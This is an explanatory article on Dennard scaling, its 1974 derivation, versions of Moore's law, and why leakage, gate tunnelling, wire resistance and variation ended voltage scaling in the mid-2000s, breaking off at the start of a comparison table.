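# The end of Dennard scaling and the debate over whether computing progress has slowed

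## What is Moore's law, and what makes a chip use power?

Dennard scaling is the rule that if engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions and voltage by the same factor, the transistor runs faster while the power per unit of chip area stays constant. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM set it out in 1974. For roughly thirty years it helped chipmakers put more transistors on each new generation of chips and run them faster without overheating. The rule failed in the mid-2000s. Transistors kept shrinking, but processors stopped getting faster at the old rate, and engineers and economists have disagreed since then about how much computing progress has slowed.

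People disagree about whether computing progress has slowed partly because they measure different things but call them by one name, usually Moore's law. Moore's law is about the number of transistors on a chip and what they cost, while Dennard scaling is about how fast those transistors run and how much power they use.

### The transistor as a switch

A modern processor is a piece of silicon carrying billions of transistors, each of which is a switch for electric current. Current flows between two terminals, the source and the drain, through a short strip of silicon called the channel. The gate is an electrode above the channel, separated from it by a thin insulating layer, traditionally silicon oxide, that is meant to block current. A voltage on the gate creates an electric field that lowers an energy barrier in the channel, which lets electrons cross. The gate voltage at which the transistor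 turns on is its threshold voltage.

A wire at the circuit's supply voltage stands for a 1, and a wire at zero volts stands for a 0. A few transistors together form a logic gate (not to be confused with a transistor's gate), a small circuit that takes 1s and 0s as inputs and puts out a single 1 or 0. The simplest, a NOT gate, needs two transistors. One connects the output to the supply when the input is 0, and the other connects the output to zero volts when the input is 1, so the output is always the opposite of the input. An AND gate puts out a 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Long chains of gates add, compare and move numbers, and a processor consists of a great many of these chains plus memory. A clock signal keeps everything in step. The clock speed is the number of cycles this signal completes per second, and one gigahertz is a billion cycles per second.

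Pairing two opposite kinds of transistor is called CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor), and it reduces the power a chip uses. Older circuits drew current even while a logic gate was only holding its last value. This had become a problem by the early to mid-1980s, and one Hewlett-Packard processor used over 7 watts, a lot for the time. In a CMOS gate the two transistors are never meant to conduct together, so current flows mainly while the output changes. According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), a gate spends only around 1 percent of its time changing even in a busy machine, and the move to CMOS cut the power of a given computation by a factor of more than 30.

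### Where the power goes

What remains is mostly the cost of flipping wires between 0 and 1. Every wire, and every transistor gate it feeds, has some capacitance, meaning that it takes a certain amount of charge to raise its voltage. To bring a capacitance C up to a voltage V, the supply has to deliver a charge of C × V, and it delivers that charge at voltage V, so the energy drawn is C × V². Half of this turns to heat in the transistor that does the charging. The other half stays on the wire until the wire next goes back to 0, and then it turns to heat as well. Harvey Mudd College's *Lecture 7*, from a course on chip design, derives the power of a whole chip from this by counting how often the flips happen:

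P = α × C × V² × f + leakage

- P is the chip's power in watts, that is, the energy it uses per second.
- α is the activity factor, the share of the capacitance that charges and discharges in an average clock cycle.
- C is the total capacitance of the chip's circuits, in farads.
- V is the supply voltage.
- f is the clock speed, in cycles per second.
- Leakage is the power lost to current that flows through transistors that are meant to be off. It equals the leakage current times V.

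The first term is the switching power. The activity factor is 1 for the clock signal, which rises and falls every cycle, and about 0.1 for ordinary logic. Random data would give 0.25, but real data changes less often. The leading digits of stored bank balances, for example, are nearly always 0.

The lecture's example is a chip from the 65-nanometre generation of the mid-2000s, running at 1.0 volt and 1 gigahertz. It has a billion transistors, 50 million in logic and 950 million in memory. The logic has a capacitance of 27 nanofarads and an activity factor of 0.1, and the memory has a capacitance of 171 nanofarads and an activity factor of 0.02. Multiplying each capacitance by its activity factor and adding the results gives about 6.1 nanofarads. Multiplying that by the square of the voltage and by the frequency gives a switching power of 6.1 watts. Leakage adds 0.86 watts.

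Halving the clock speed halves the switching power, to 3.1 watts, but the chip then takes twice as long over each job, so the energy per job stays the same. Voltage matters most because it is the only term in the formula that is squared. Cutting the supply voltage by 30 percent, to 0.7 volts, lowers the switching power to 3.0 watts, because 0.7 squared is 0.49. Each operation then uses about half the energy, and the chip is as fast as before if the transistors can keep up. Processors ran at 5 volts in the late 1980s. Going from 5 volts to 1 cuts the energy of each flip 25-fold, before counting any gain from smaller wires.

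Lowering the supply voltage slows a transistor unless its threshold voltage falls too, because the current through a switched-on transistor is roughly proportional to the supply voltage minus the threshold voltage. But a transistor with a lower threshold leaks more when it is off. In the lecture's technology, a transistor with a threshold of 0.3 volts leaks ten times as much as one with a threshold of 0.4 volts, so the example uses the fast, leaky kind in only 5 percent of its logic. Using the leaky kind throughout would, by the same arithmetic, bring leakage to about 5.8 watts, nearly as much power as all the switching uses.

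All this power turns into heat, which has to be removed. The National Research Council put the limit for air cooling at about 130 watts per processor, and a phone has to stay under a few watts to be comfortable to hold. Power density, the power per unit of chip area, determines how hard the heat is to remove.

### Moore's law in its several versions

Moore's law comes from *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965), which Gordon Moore wrote as director of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chipmaker. Moore asked how many components a chip should hold to make each component as cheap as possible. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them. Beyond some point, though, the growing risk that a defect ruins the whole chip outweighs this saving, and the cost per component rises again. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest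 at about 50 components per chip. That number had been doubling roughly every year, and Moore expected it to keep doubling for at least ten more years, reaching 65,000 by 1975. He based the trend on only five data points, from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

Moore's forecast is about the number of components on a chip and their cost. He mentions speed only briefly, when discussing whether anyone could remove the heat from tens of thousands of components on one chip. He thought it was possible, and added that smaller dimensions would let a circuit run faster at the same power per unit area. This anticipated Dennard scaling by nine years, but his forecast does not depend on it.

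Ten years later Moore, who had by then co-founded Intel, examined what had driven the growth. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, split the roughly 65,000-fold increase since 1959 into three parts. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32, or 640 together. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called "device and circuit cleverness", mostly ways of wasting less of the chip's surface. This last source was nearly used up because the newest memory chips had little wasted surface left to recover, so Moore expected the pace to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

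Moore predicted the new pace correctly, but the slowdown came almost at once, earlier than he expected. Mollick (2006), a history of the law, explains that he was counting on a new kind of memory chip, the charge-coupled device, which failed commercially because natural background radiation disrupted it. Mollick's fit to 43 memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s shows density doubling about every 26 months.

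The third version, a doubling every 18 months, is the one most people quote, but Moore disowned it. "I never said 18 months," he told an interviewer in *Gordon E. Moore* (Scientific American, 1997). *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2021) suggests that the figure came from memory chips. From the mid-1970s, a new generation with four times the capacity of the last came out every three years, which is one doubling per 18 months. Another account credits David House, an Intel executive, who predicted in 1975 that chip *performance* would double every 18 months because chips would have more transistors and the transistors would also be faster. Over ten years, doubling every year multiplies the number of transistors by about 1,000, doubling every 18 months by about 100, and doubling every two years by 32.

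House's figure describes processor performance rather than the number of transistors, and popular usage has mostly followed House. The National Academies' *Computer and Semiconductor Technology Trends and Implications* notes that the press took to calling the steady doubling of processor performance "Moore's Law", although the law itself was a narrow observation about the economics of making chips. Mollick's history gives an example of performance doubling without an increase in transistors. Intel's 1989 version of its 486 processor ran 20 million instructions per second, and its 1991 version ran 41 million with the same number of transistors. The standard modern wording, as in Intel's *Press Kit* on the subject, follows Moore in stating that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years with minimal rise in cost.

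### Technology nodes

Chipmakers increase transistor counts in steps called technology nodes. Each node is a new generation of manufacturing equipment and methods, named for a length in nanometres (billionths of a metre). Historically, the smallest feature a factory could reliably make shrank by 30 percent with each new node. Because a transistor's length and width both shrank by that much, it needed about half the silicon (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), and twice as many fit in a square millimetre. The cost of processing a given area of silicon rose only slowly over the long run, so transistors also got cheaper. According to Flamm, new nodes came about every three years until the mid-1990s and about every two years after that.

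A node's name once matched two lengths on the chip that were about equal, the length of the transistor's gate and half the spacing between neighbouring wires. From the mid-1990s the two lengths diverged, because chipmakers shortened gates faster than any other feature to gain speed. According to the journalist Samuel K. Moore in *The Node Is Nonsense* (2020), the 130-nanometre node had 70-nanometre gates, while Intel's 22-nanometre node of 2011 had 26-nanometre gates and no obvious 22-nanometre feature.

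The gap has since become very wide. At today's "2 nanometre" node, neighbouring gates sit about 48 nanometres apart and neighbouring wires 22, according to Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026), a guide to the forecasts of the Belgian research centre imec. Names do not reliably rank different companies' chips either. Intel's 18A, nominally 1.8 nanometres, spaces its gates 50 nanometres apart, while the 3-nanometre node of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC spaces them 45 apart, according to Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*. TSMC's chip is not necessarily denser, because gate spacing is only one of the lengths that decide how many transistors fit. A claim about progress therefore has to rest on measured density rather than the node's name.

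### Five measures of progress

For a long time, smaller transistors were also faster, cheaper and more energy-efficient, so five measures improved together. Each measure also depends on things other than transistor size.

| Measure | Unit | Ways to improve it without smaller transistors |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | transistors per square millimetre | pack the circuits more tightly |
| Clock speed | cycles per second | do less work in each cycle; raise the voltage |
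| Performance | speed on a set of test programs | do more work in each cycle; add processors |
| Cost per transistor | dollars | process larger discs of silicon; reduce defects |
| Energy per operation | joules | lower the voltage; simplify the design |

Some of the remedies in the last column work against each other. Raising the voltage to run a faster clock uses more energy on every operation. Intel's Pentium 4 of the early 2000s shows how large the effect could be. With the gains from better manufacturing taken out, it was about 6 times as fast as the 486 and used 23 times the power, so each instruction took about 4 times the energy. Buyers saw the performance of a single processor on standard tests grow by more than 50 percent a year for 16 years, and the power of the fastest processors rose from 5–10 watts in 1990 to 100–150 watts in 2004.

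Power then stopped rising because cooling could not handle more, and the five measures stopped moving together. There is no real dispute that clock speed stalled. The debate is over which of the other four slowed, when, and on what kind of chip.

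## What did Dennard scaling promise?

The five measures improved together for so long largely because of Dennard scaling. This rule sets how much to change each dimension, each voltage and the make-up of the silicon so that a small transistor behaves like a scale model of a large one. Researchers at IBM worked it out while trying to design a cheaper memory chip.

### The 1974 paper

In 1970 IBM wanted a memory to fill the gap between cheap but slow magnetic disks and fast but expensive main memory. The target was a thousandth of a cent per bit, about 1,000 times cheaper than main memory at the time. Dennard's manager, Dale Critchlow, recalled in *MOSFET Scaling* (1999) that this meant shrinking transistors about fivefold, to a channel length of roughly 1 micron (1,000 nanometres). He and Dennard decided to scale down a 5-micron transistor they already understood well. Within a few days, Dennard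 and a colleague, Fritz Gaensslen, derived the scaling rule.

If only the channel is shortened, the transistor eventually stops turning off properly. Around the source and the drain lie depletion regions, zones of silicon that mobile charge has left. They take up little of a long channel, but in a short one they reach under much of the gate. The drain voltage then starts to control the channel as well, and the threshold voltage falls. To prevent this, the depletion regions have to shrink along with everything else. Their width is proportional to the square root of the ratio of voltage to doping, which is the concentration of impurity atoms added to silicon to control how it conducts. Dividing the voltage by some factor and multiplying the doping by the same factor therefore narrows the regions by that factor.

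In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (1974), Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues tested this scaling with a factor of five. They also built an improved version of the transistor, using an ion beam to place the impurity atoms at chosen depths.

| | Conventional transistor | Scaled down by 5 | Improved small design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel length | 5 microns | 1 micron | about 1 micron |
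| Gate insulator thickness | 100 nanometres | 20 nanometres | 35 nanometres |
| Maximum drain voltage | 12–15 volts | 3 volts | 4 volts |
| Threshold voltage | about 2 volts | 0.4 volts | 0.9 volts |

When the team divided the large transistor's voltages and currents by five, its measured curves nearly matched those of the small one. The threshold voltage also fell fivefold, as predicted. The team attributed the exact match in current partly to luck, since they were unsure of the precise channel lengths. Larger devices on the same chip showed that electrons moved about 10 percent less easily through the more heavily doped silicon.

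When Dennard first presented the work at a conference in 1972, the audience laughed at the 20-nanometre insulator, because many engineers thought 100 nanometres was close to the practical limit for manufacturing. The improved design relied on an ion beam, which let the team use a thicker insulator while keeping the transistors about as fast. They made working transistors with channels as short as 0.5 microns, though below about 1 micron the threshold voltage began to drop quickly. In 1975 the group reported a memory chip storing about 8,000 bits, with features shrunk from 3.75 microns to 1.25.

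### Deriving the rule

Under Dennard scaling, designers divide every length by a factor k, including the channel's length and width, the thickness of the gate insulator and the size of the wires. They also divide every voltage by k, including the threshold voltage, and multiply the doping by k.

The electric field is voltage divided by distance. Dennard scaling shrinks both by the same factor, k, so the field stays the same, which is why engineers often call the rule constant-field scaling. The unchanged field puts no extra strain on the insulator and moves electrons at the same speed as before.

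The current through a switched-on transistor is the width of the channel times the charge per unit area times the speed of the electrons. Scaling does not change the speed. It also does not change the charge per unit area, because an insulator k times thinner lets the gate attract k times as much charge per volt, but the voltage is k times lower. Only the width shrinks, so the current falls by a factor of k.

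Capacitance is proportional to area divided by insulator thickness. The area falls by a factor of k² and the thickness by a factor of k, so the capacitance also falls by a factor of k. The time a transistor takes to switch the next one is the charge it must deliver (capacitance times voltage) divided by its current. Capacitance, voltage and current each fall by a factor of k, so the switching time does too, and the circuit is k times faster.

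Voltage and current each fall by a factor of k, so each transistor's power, which is their product, falls by k². Dennard and his co-authors calculated power this way, which suited the circuits of 1974 that drew current all the time. The switching-power formula for CMOS circuits, C × V² × f, gives the same answer, because capacitance and voltage each fall by k while frequency rises by k. Each transistor also takes up k² times less area, so power per unit of chip area stays constant.

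| Quantity | How it follows | Changes by | With k = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions and voltages | the designer sets them | 1/k | 0.7 |
| Doping | the designer sets it | k | 1.4 |
| Electric field | voltage ÷ distance | 1 | 1 |
| Current | width × charge per area × electron speed | 1/k | 0.7 |
| Capacitance | area ÷ insulator thickness | 1/k | 0.7 |
| Delay | capacitance × voltage ÷ current | 1/k | 0.7 |
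| Energy per switch | capacitance × voltage² | 1/k³ | 0.36 |
| Power per transistor | voltage × current | 1/k² | 0.5 |
| Transistor density | 1 ÷ area | k² | 2 |
| Power density | power per transistor × density | 1 | 1 |

### One generation, then ten

The National Research Council gives 1.4 as the typical k for one technology node, which matches the 30 percent shrink that defined a node. An imaginary chip of 100 square millimetres might have 100 million transistors, run at 1 gigahertz and use 50 watts. One generation later, the same area holds 200 million transistors running at 1.4 gigahertz. Each transistor uses half as much power, so the chip still uses 50 watts and needs no better cooling. It can do 2.8 times as much switching per second on the same power because each switch takes 2.8 times less energy. A company that did not need the extra transistors could instead make the old design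 in half the area, running 1.4 times as fast on 25 watts.

These gains compound. The table below uses the square root of 2 (about 1.4) for k and starts from a 5-volt supply.

| Generations | Transistor density | Speed | Energy per switch | Power density | Supply voltage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2× | 1.4× | 1/2.8 | 1× | 3.5 V |
| 2 | 4× | 2× | 1/8 | 1× | 2.5 V |
| 4 | 16× | 4× | 1/64 | 1× | 1.25 V |
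| 6 | 64× | 8× | 1/512 | 1× | 0.63 V |
| 10 | 1,024× | 32× | 1/32,768 | 1× | 0.16 V |

Ten generations take 20 to 30 years, at two to three years each. Moore's law covers only the density column. The speed and energy columns depend on the voltage falling on schedule, and by the tenth generation it has to be very low. The threshold voltage has to fall in the same proportion, for example from 0.8 volts to 0.025 volts.

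### What would not scale

Dennard and his co-authors identified two things that would not shrink as the rule required.

One thing that did not scale was the way a transistor turns off. Below the threshold voltage, some current still flows, falling exponentially as the gate voltage drops. Dennard and colleagues found that it fell at the same rate in the large and the small device, because the rate depends on temperature and not on the transistor's size. If the current falls tenfold for every 0.1 volts, as in the 65-nanometre example, a threshold of 2 volts leaves room for 20 tenfold reductions between on and off, and a threshold of 0.4 volts leaves room for four. Dividing the absolute temperature by the scaling factor k would restore the scaling, but for k = 5 that means running the chip at around −210°C. The cold would also make electrons move more easily, so the current would no longer follow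 the scaling rule. For a chip at room temperature, they wrote, "one must accept the fact that the subthreshold behavior does not scale as desired". They were worried about memory chips, which store each bit as a small charge that leakage can drain away. Three decades later, the same effect ended Dennard scaling for processors.

The other problem was the wires. A wire's resistance is proportional to its length divided by its cross-section. Scaling divides the length by k and the cross-section by k², so the resistance goes up by k. Three things follow:

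- The voltage lost along a wire stays the same while the supply voltage falls, so the wire wastes a share of the supply k times larger.
- The time a wire takes to respond is its resistance times its capacitance, which does not change. The transistors at either end get k times faster and the wire between them does not.
- Each unit of cross-section carries k times more current, which can make the wire less reliable.

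Dennard and his colleagues suggested widening the wires that carry power, and chipmakers later added more layers of wiring, kept some wires thick and switched to copper. But the 1974 calculation covers only wires that get shorter along with the circuit. A wire that runs the full width of a chip stays the same length, and its delay grows by k² with each generation unless designers add amplifying circuits along it. Kogge (2011) notes in his lecture slides, *Introduction to CMOS VLSI Design*, that a signal can no longer cross a chip in one clock cycle.

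Another, smaller obstacle was that part of the voltage across each depletion region comes from the silicon itself and barely changes when the supply voltage does. To compensate, the team reduced a separate fixed voltage, applied to the silicon beneath the transistor, by more than a factor of k.

### How chipmakers departed from the rule

Bohr (2007), writing from Intel in *A 30 Year Retrospective on Dennard's MOSFET Scaling Paper*, said the rule became "a roadmap for the semiconductor industry". That description is fair for dimensions. Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006) wrote in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* that the main dimensions of a transistor had shrunk about 100-fold since the early 1970s. Voltage had fallen only roughly 12-fold, from 12–15 volts for the conventional transistor in the 1974 paper to 1–1.2 volts. The electric field, which the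 rule holds constant, had therefore risen throughout that period.

Much of the gap dates from a long stretch at 5 volts. In the early 1970s makers of the new transistors lowered their supplies from 10–20 volts to 5, because the popular logic chips of the day ran at 5 volts and customers wanted parts that worked together. Many of the early 5-volt chips would have been faster at a higher voltage. Manufacturers then shrank transistors for about 15 years without lowering the supply. According to Critchlow, companies had invested heavily in 5-volt parts, their marketing staff resisted a change, and 5-volt chips were awkward to connect to 3.3-volt ones. Critchlow adds that staying at 5 volts made chips more uniform. A higher voltage allows a longer channel at the same speed, so a printing error of a given size is a smaller fraction of the channel's length.

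If the voltage stays constant while the transistor's dimensions shrink by k, the chip produces more heat per unit area. In simple theory, the stronger field moves electrons faster, so the transistor speeds up by k² and power density rises by k³, or 2.7 times per generation. But real electrons approach a top speed in strong fields, so Dennard, Cai and Kumar assumed that the circuit would speed up by only k. Power density then rises by k², doubling every generation. The industry could still hold the voltage constant partly because the move to CMOS sharply cut power in the 1980s, and partly because better insulators could withstand stronger fields.

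By around 1990 heat and reliability had forced a change, and chipmakers moved to 3.3 volts, then 2.5, then 1.8. Researchers differ on how fast voltage fell in this period. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, found that processor supply voltage fell roughly in proportion to feature size from the 0.5-micron generation to the 0.13-micron one, as the rule requires. Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues, in *CPU DB*, a database of 790 processors, found that it fell only as roughly the square root of feature size over nearly the same span. Mark Horowitz worked on both papers. Much of the difference seems to come from the starting point. A line from 5 volts at 0.5 microns to 1.3 volts at 0.13 microns is exactly proportional, but many chips had already moved to 3.3 volts by the 0.5-micron generation, and a line that starts there is much flatter. Dennard, Cai and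 Kumar also found that voltage followed the square root of feature size, over the whole history of scaling. If voltage falls by only the square root of k, power density rises by a factor of k, or about 40 percent per generation.

Clock speed also departed from the rule, under which it should rise 1.4-fold per generation, in step with transistor speed. Horowitz and colleagues put the actual rate at about twofold. The extra speed came from doing less work in each cycle. A processor handles instructions in a pipeline, a kind of assembly line in which each instruction moves on one stage at every tick of the clock. Dividing the work into more, smaller stages lets the clock tick faster. Intel's 80386 processor of 1985 had two stages, and the last version of the Pentium 4 had more than 30.

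Engineers measure the work in a clock cycle by counting how many NOT gates, each driving four others, a signal could pass through in that time. Under Dennard scaling, gate delay and cycle time would shrink together, so the count would stay constant. According to the National Research Council, it fell from 60–90 at the end of the 1980s to 12–25 in 2003–2004. Critchlow estimates that over about 25 years from 1975, transistors became around 100 times faster while the clock speed of leading processors rose about 3,000-fold. He credits the remaining factor of 30 to better circuits, better processor designs and the move to CMOS. Danowitz and colleagues estimated that processors in 2012 would have run at about 500 megahertz if clock speeds had followed transistor speed alone.

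In the same data, feature size fell 16-fold from the 80386 to the Pentium 4. Under the rule, voltage would also have fallen 16-fold and clock speed would have risen 16-fold, leaving power density unchanged. Instead, voltage fell about fourfold and clock speed rose about 200-fold. Power density depends on the square of voltage, so the fourfold shortfall in voltage multiplies it by 16. The excess clock speed multiplies it by another 12.5, for a calculated increase of about 200-fold.

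The measured increase was about 32-fold. Designers had avoided the rest with techniques such as clock gating, which stops the clock signal from reaching idle parts of the chip. Horowitz and colleagues, who found a similar 30-fold rise, attributed it mainly to faster clocks and other performance improvements. The split above suggests that voltage mattered at least as much over the whole period, although the two causes overlap, since a higher voltage helps a clock run faster. Wiring also added heat, because more complex processors needed more connections between their parts, and the capacitance of these connections grew faster than the rule allows for.

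The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that without Dennard scaling, adding transistors would eventually have melted the chip. That is right over the very long run if every transistor is to stay in use. But transistor counts in processors grew about 16,000-fold in the 25 years after the 80386, while power density mostly rose and Dennard scaling held only loosely. Chipmakers could run each generation hotter than the last until the fastest processors neared the limit of air cooling, around 2004. The supply voltage of those processors had begun to fall more slowly a few years earlier, at the 180-nanometre node.

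## Why did Dennard scaling break down?

Supply voltage stopped falling on schedule because leakage kept threshold voltage from going any lower. At about the same time, electrons began to pass straight through the gate insulator, narrow wires conducted worse, and transistors on the same chip differed more from one another. Leakage below the threshold was the most basic problem, because shrinking a transistor does nothing to reduce it.

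### Leakage and the 60-millivolt limit

Heat gives the electrons in a transistor's source a range of energies, so a few always have enough to get over the energy barrier in the channel, even when the transistor is off. The number that get over falls exponentially as the barrier rises. Taur (2002), in *CMOS design near the limit of scaling*, gives the current through a switched-off transistor as:

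off-current = I₀ × exp(−q × Vt ÷ (m × kB × T))

- I₀ is the current at the threshold voltage.
- Vt is the threshold voltage.
- q is the charge of an electron.
- kB is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy (it has nothing to do with the scaling factor k).
- T is the absolute temperature.
- m is the number of volts by which the gate voltage must change to move the barrier by one volt. It is usually about 1.2.

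To cut the current tenfold, the exponent has to grow by 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10. That takes a voltage of 2.3 × m × kB × T ÷ q. At room temperature, kB × T ÷ q is about 26 millivolts, and 2.3 times that is about 60. The factor m cannot be less than 1, since the gate can at best move the barrier volt for volt. At room temperature, a transistor that works by holding electrons behind a barrier therefore needs at least 60 millivolts for each tenfold change in current, whatever its size.

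Real transistors need a larger voltage change to cut the current tenfold. Taur treats 1.3 as the highest reasonable value of m, which gives about 80 millivolts at room temperature. Processors run hotter than that, and at 100°C, kB × T ÷ q is 32 millivolts, so the same transistor needs about 96 millivolts. This accounts for the tenfold rise in leakage per 0.1 volts in the 65-nanometre example.

Taur estimated that on a chip with 100 million transistors running at 1 volt, a switched-off transistor should leak no more than a few hundredths of a microampere on average. At 0.03 microamperes each, the chip leaks 3 amperes and wastes 3 watts. Lowering the threshold voltage by 100 millivolts raises this to 30 watts, at a time when the best processors used 50 to 100 watts for switching. Lowering it by another 100 millivolts would raise the waste to 300 watts, more than twice what air cooling can remove.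 Taur concluded that the threshold voltage could not go much below 0.2 volts at operating temperature.

Leakage had been growing for years. Four Intel engineers, Bohr, Chau and colleagues (2007), wrote in *The High-k Solution* that each generation of transistors used to carry about 30 percent more current when on and leak about three times as much when off. At that rate, leakage increases about 240-fold over five generations. This mattered little while leakage was a tiny share of a chip's power. Once it became a large share, it heated the chip enough to cause more leakage, which heated the chip further.

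### From a threshold floor to a supply floor

With the threshold stuck at 0.2 volts, designers could still lower the supply voltage, but the transistors would slow down. Switching time is proportional to the supply voltage divided by the current, and the current is roughly proportional to the supply voltage minus the threshold. Applying these two rules gives the following figures:

| Supply voltage | Supply minus threshold | Switching time | Energy per switch |
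|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 V | 0.8 V | 1× | 1× |
| 0.7 V | 0.5 V | 1.12× | 0.49× |
| 0.5 V | 0.3 V | 1.33× | 0.25× |
| 0.3 V | 0.1 V | 2.4× | 0.09× |

If the threshold voltage stays fixed, lowering the supply voltage reduces the speed gained from smaller transistors, and the loss grows quickly as the supply approaches the threshold. Taur thought the threshold in a fast chip should be at most about 0.3 times the supply voltage, and he put the lowest practical supply at about 1 volt.

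In the table, 0.7 volts looks like a good choice because it halves the energy for a 12 percent loss of speed. Whether to choose it depends on how much extra energy the designer will accept for more speed. Horowitz and colleagues treat this as an optimisation problem. If we built the same circuit in every possible way and plotted each version's speed against its energy per operation, the best versions would form a curve. A small increase in energy raises speed a lot at the slow end of the curve but only slightly at the fast end.

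A designer can make a chip faster by raising the supply voltage, which increases switching energy, or by lowering the threshold voltage, which increases leakage. In the most efficient design, a small gain in speed takes the same extra energy either way. If it took less through the threshold, the designer could lower both voltages slightly and get the same speed for less energy. Horowitz and colleagues cite a calculation by Nose and Sakurai that this balance occurs when leakage is about 30 percent of the switching power. Leakage anywhere from 20 to 100 percent of the switching power adds less than 10 percent to the total energy. Fast chips of the early 2000s therefore leaked heavily by design, because raising their threshold and supply voltages to stop the leakage would have used more power overall.

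Horowitz and colleagues worked out the best pairs of voltages for a NOT gate at the 90-nanometre node, at 80°C. The last column below shows how much energy a small increase in speed takes, relative to the top row.

| Supply voltage | Best threshold voltage | Cost of extra speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 V | 0.321 V | 1 |
| 0.70 V | 0.189 V | 6 |
| 0.85 V | 0.183 V | 25 |
| 1.00 V | 0.182 V | 61 |

Dennard scaling lowers the supply and threshold voltages together. In this table, the best threshold stays almost the same as the supply drops from 1 volt to 0.7, and then rises. Dennard and colleagues came to the same conclusion in 2006. They found that at the 90-nanometre node, with a supply of 1 to 1.2 volts, lowering both voltages for the next generation would use more total power at a given performance than leaving them unchanged.

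The floor of about 1 volt applies to fast processors, and slower chips can go below it. A chip can even run with its supply voltage below the threshold voltage, switching on leakage current alone. Horowitz and colleagues estimate that such a chip is 100 to 1,000 times slower than an efficient low-voltage design and uses only half the energy per operation. Circuits that are often idle need higher voltages. If a circuit works only 1 percent of the time but leaks all the time, its best threshold is about 160 millivolts higher, its supply has to rise by about 40 percent to keep the same speed, and each operation uses about twice the energy. Designers can avoid this by cutting the power to idle circuits.

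Cooling is the one direct way round the 60-millivolt limit, because the limit is proportional to absolute temperature. At −50°C it drops to about 44 millivolts. Dennard and colleagues reported that, in tests, redesigning 65-nanometre circuits for that temperature cut the energy per switch about 2.5-fold. IBM and others had cooled a few large mainframes, but refrigerators use power too, and cooling never spread to ordinary computers.

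### Tunnelling through the gate insulator

Taur calculated that the gate keeps control of the channel only if the insulator's thickness is about 1/20 to 1/25 of the channel's length. A 25-nanometre channel therefore needs an insulator about 1 to 1.25 nanometres thick, which is only a few atoms of silicon dioxide.

An insulator that thin leaks current. An electron behaves partly as a wave, which extends a short way into a barrier even when the electron lacks the energy to cross it. If the barrier is thin enough, the wave reaches the far side and the electron sometimes appears there, an effect called tunnelling. The resulting current rises exponentially as the insulator gets thinner, and lowering the voltage hardly reduces it. Unlike leakage below the threshold, it flows mainly in transistors that are on.

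Taur calculated that the gate insulator could be no thinner than 1.0 to 1.5 nanometres, assuming that a chip has about 0.1 square centimetres of gate area in use and can tolerate a leakage current of 10 amperes per square centimetre, or 1 ampere in all. Bohr and colleagues write that current began to leak through the insulator in Intel's chips of 2001 and that the leakage was about 100 times as strong in the chips of 2003. By then the insulator was already within Taur's range at 1.2 nanometres, or five atoms, down from about 100 nanometres in the 1960s. Intel kept it at 1.2 nanometres for the next generation.

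By this stage, thinning the oxide also brought smaller benefits. Electrons in the channel gather about 1 nanometre below the silicon surface, which has the same effect as adding 0.4 nanometres of oxide. The silicon gate also loses some of its charge near the insulator. According to Taur, the two effects together reduce the charge in the channel by about 20 percent when the oxide is 2 nanometres thick.

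The two kinds of leakage are also hard to reduce together. A thicker insulator reduces tunnelling but weakens the gate's control over the barrier. That raises m, so it takes more millivolts to change the current tenfold, and the transistor needs a higher threshold voltage to keep leakage through the barrier the same.

### Wires and variation

The resistance of very narrow copper wires rises faster than the 1974 calculation implied, because electrons scatter off the wires' surfaces and the boundaries between crystals in the metal. Dennard and colleagues expected this to matter only after several more generations, since designers run long connections through thicker wires. The amplifiers that designers add along those connections also use energy, which offsets part of the energy saved by making everything smaller.

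Drew Wingard, chief technology officer of the chip-design firm Sonics, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *FinFET Scaling Reaches Thermal Limit* that shrinking a circuit used to reduce the stray capacitance of its wires by making them both shorter and narrower, and now does so only by making them shorter. Older wires were wide and flat, and most of their capacitance was to the layers above and below, so narrowing a wire reduced it. Today's wires sit so close together that most of the capacitance is between their sides. Shortening the wires still reduces capacitance by the factor of k that Dennard scaling assumes, but chipmakers lost the extra reduction that had partly made up for voltages falling too slowly.

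Variation in threshold voltage increases a chip's total leakage because leakage rises exponentially as the threshold falls. Suppose leakage changes tenfold for every 100 millivolts of threshold. If half the transistors on a chip have a threshold 50 millivolts below the target and half have one 50 millivolts above it, the average is on target. But the low half leak 3.2 times the intended amount and the high half leak 0.32 times, so the chip leaks about 1.7 times as much as planned.

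In 2006 Dennard and colleagues estimated that normal manufacturing variation makes leakage vary tenfold, equivalent to about 100 millivolts of threshold voltage. To keep the leakiest chips within limits, a manufacturer has to raise the target threshold by that much and then raise the supply voltage to recover the speed. They calculated that without this variation, chips could run at the same speed on half the energy per operation. Horowitz and colleagues found that setting the supply voltage separately for each chip removes nearly all the penalty from small differences between chips and about half the penalty from large ones. This cannot correct for differences between neighbouring transistors, which grow as transistors shrink, partly because a small channel contains so few impurity atoms that chance differences in their number matter. On-chip memory is affected most because it uses the smallest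 transistors, and at low voltages some of its cells fail to hold their data.

### The arithmetic with voltage fixed

The imaginary chip from earlier has 100 million transistors and uses 50 watts at 1 gigahertz. Under Dennard scaling, its successor needed no extra power. If the voltage stays fixed, each transistor's capacitance still falls by a factor of 1.4, so the energy per switch falls by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2.8. The new chip has twice as many transistors, so at 1 gigahertz it uses 50 × 2 ÷ 1.4, or about 71 watts, and at 1.4 gigahertz it uses 100 watts. The table compares one generation under each set of assumptions.

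| Quantity | Dennard scaling | Fixed voltage, same clock speed | Fixed voltage, faster clock |
|---|---|---|---|
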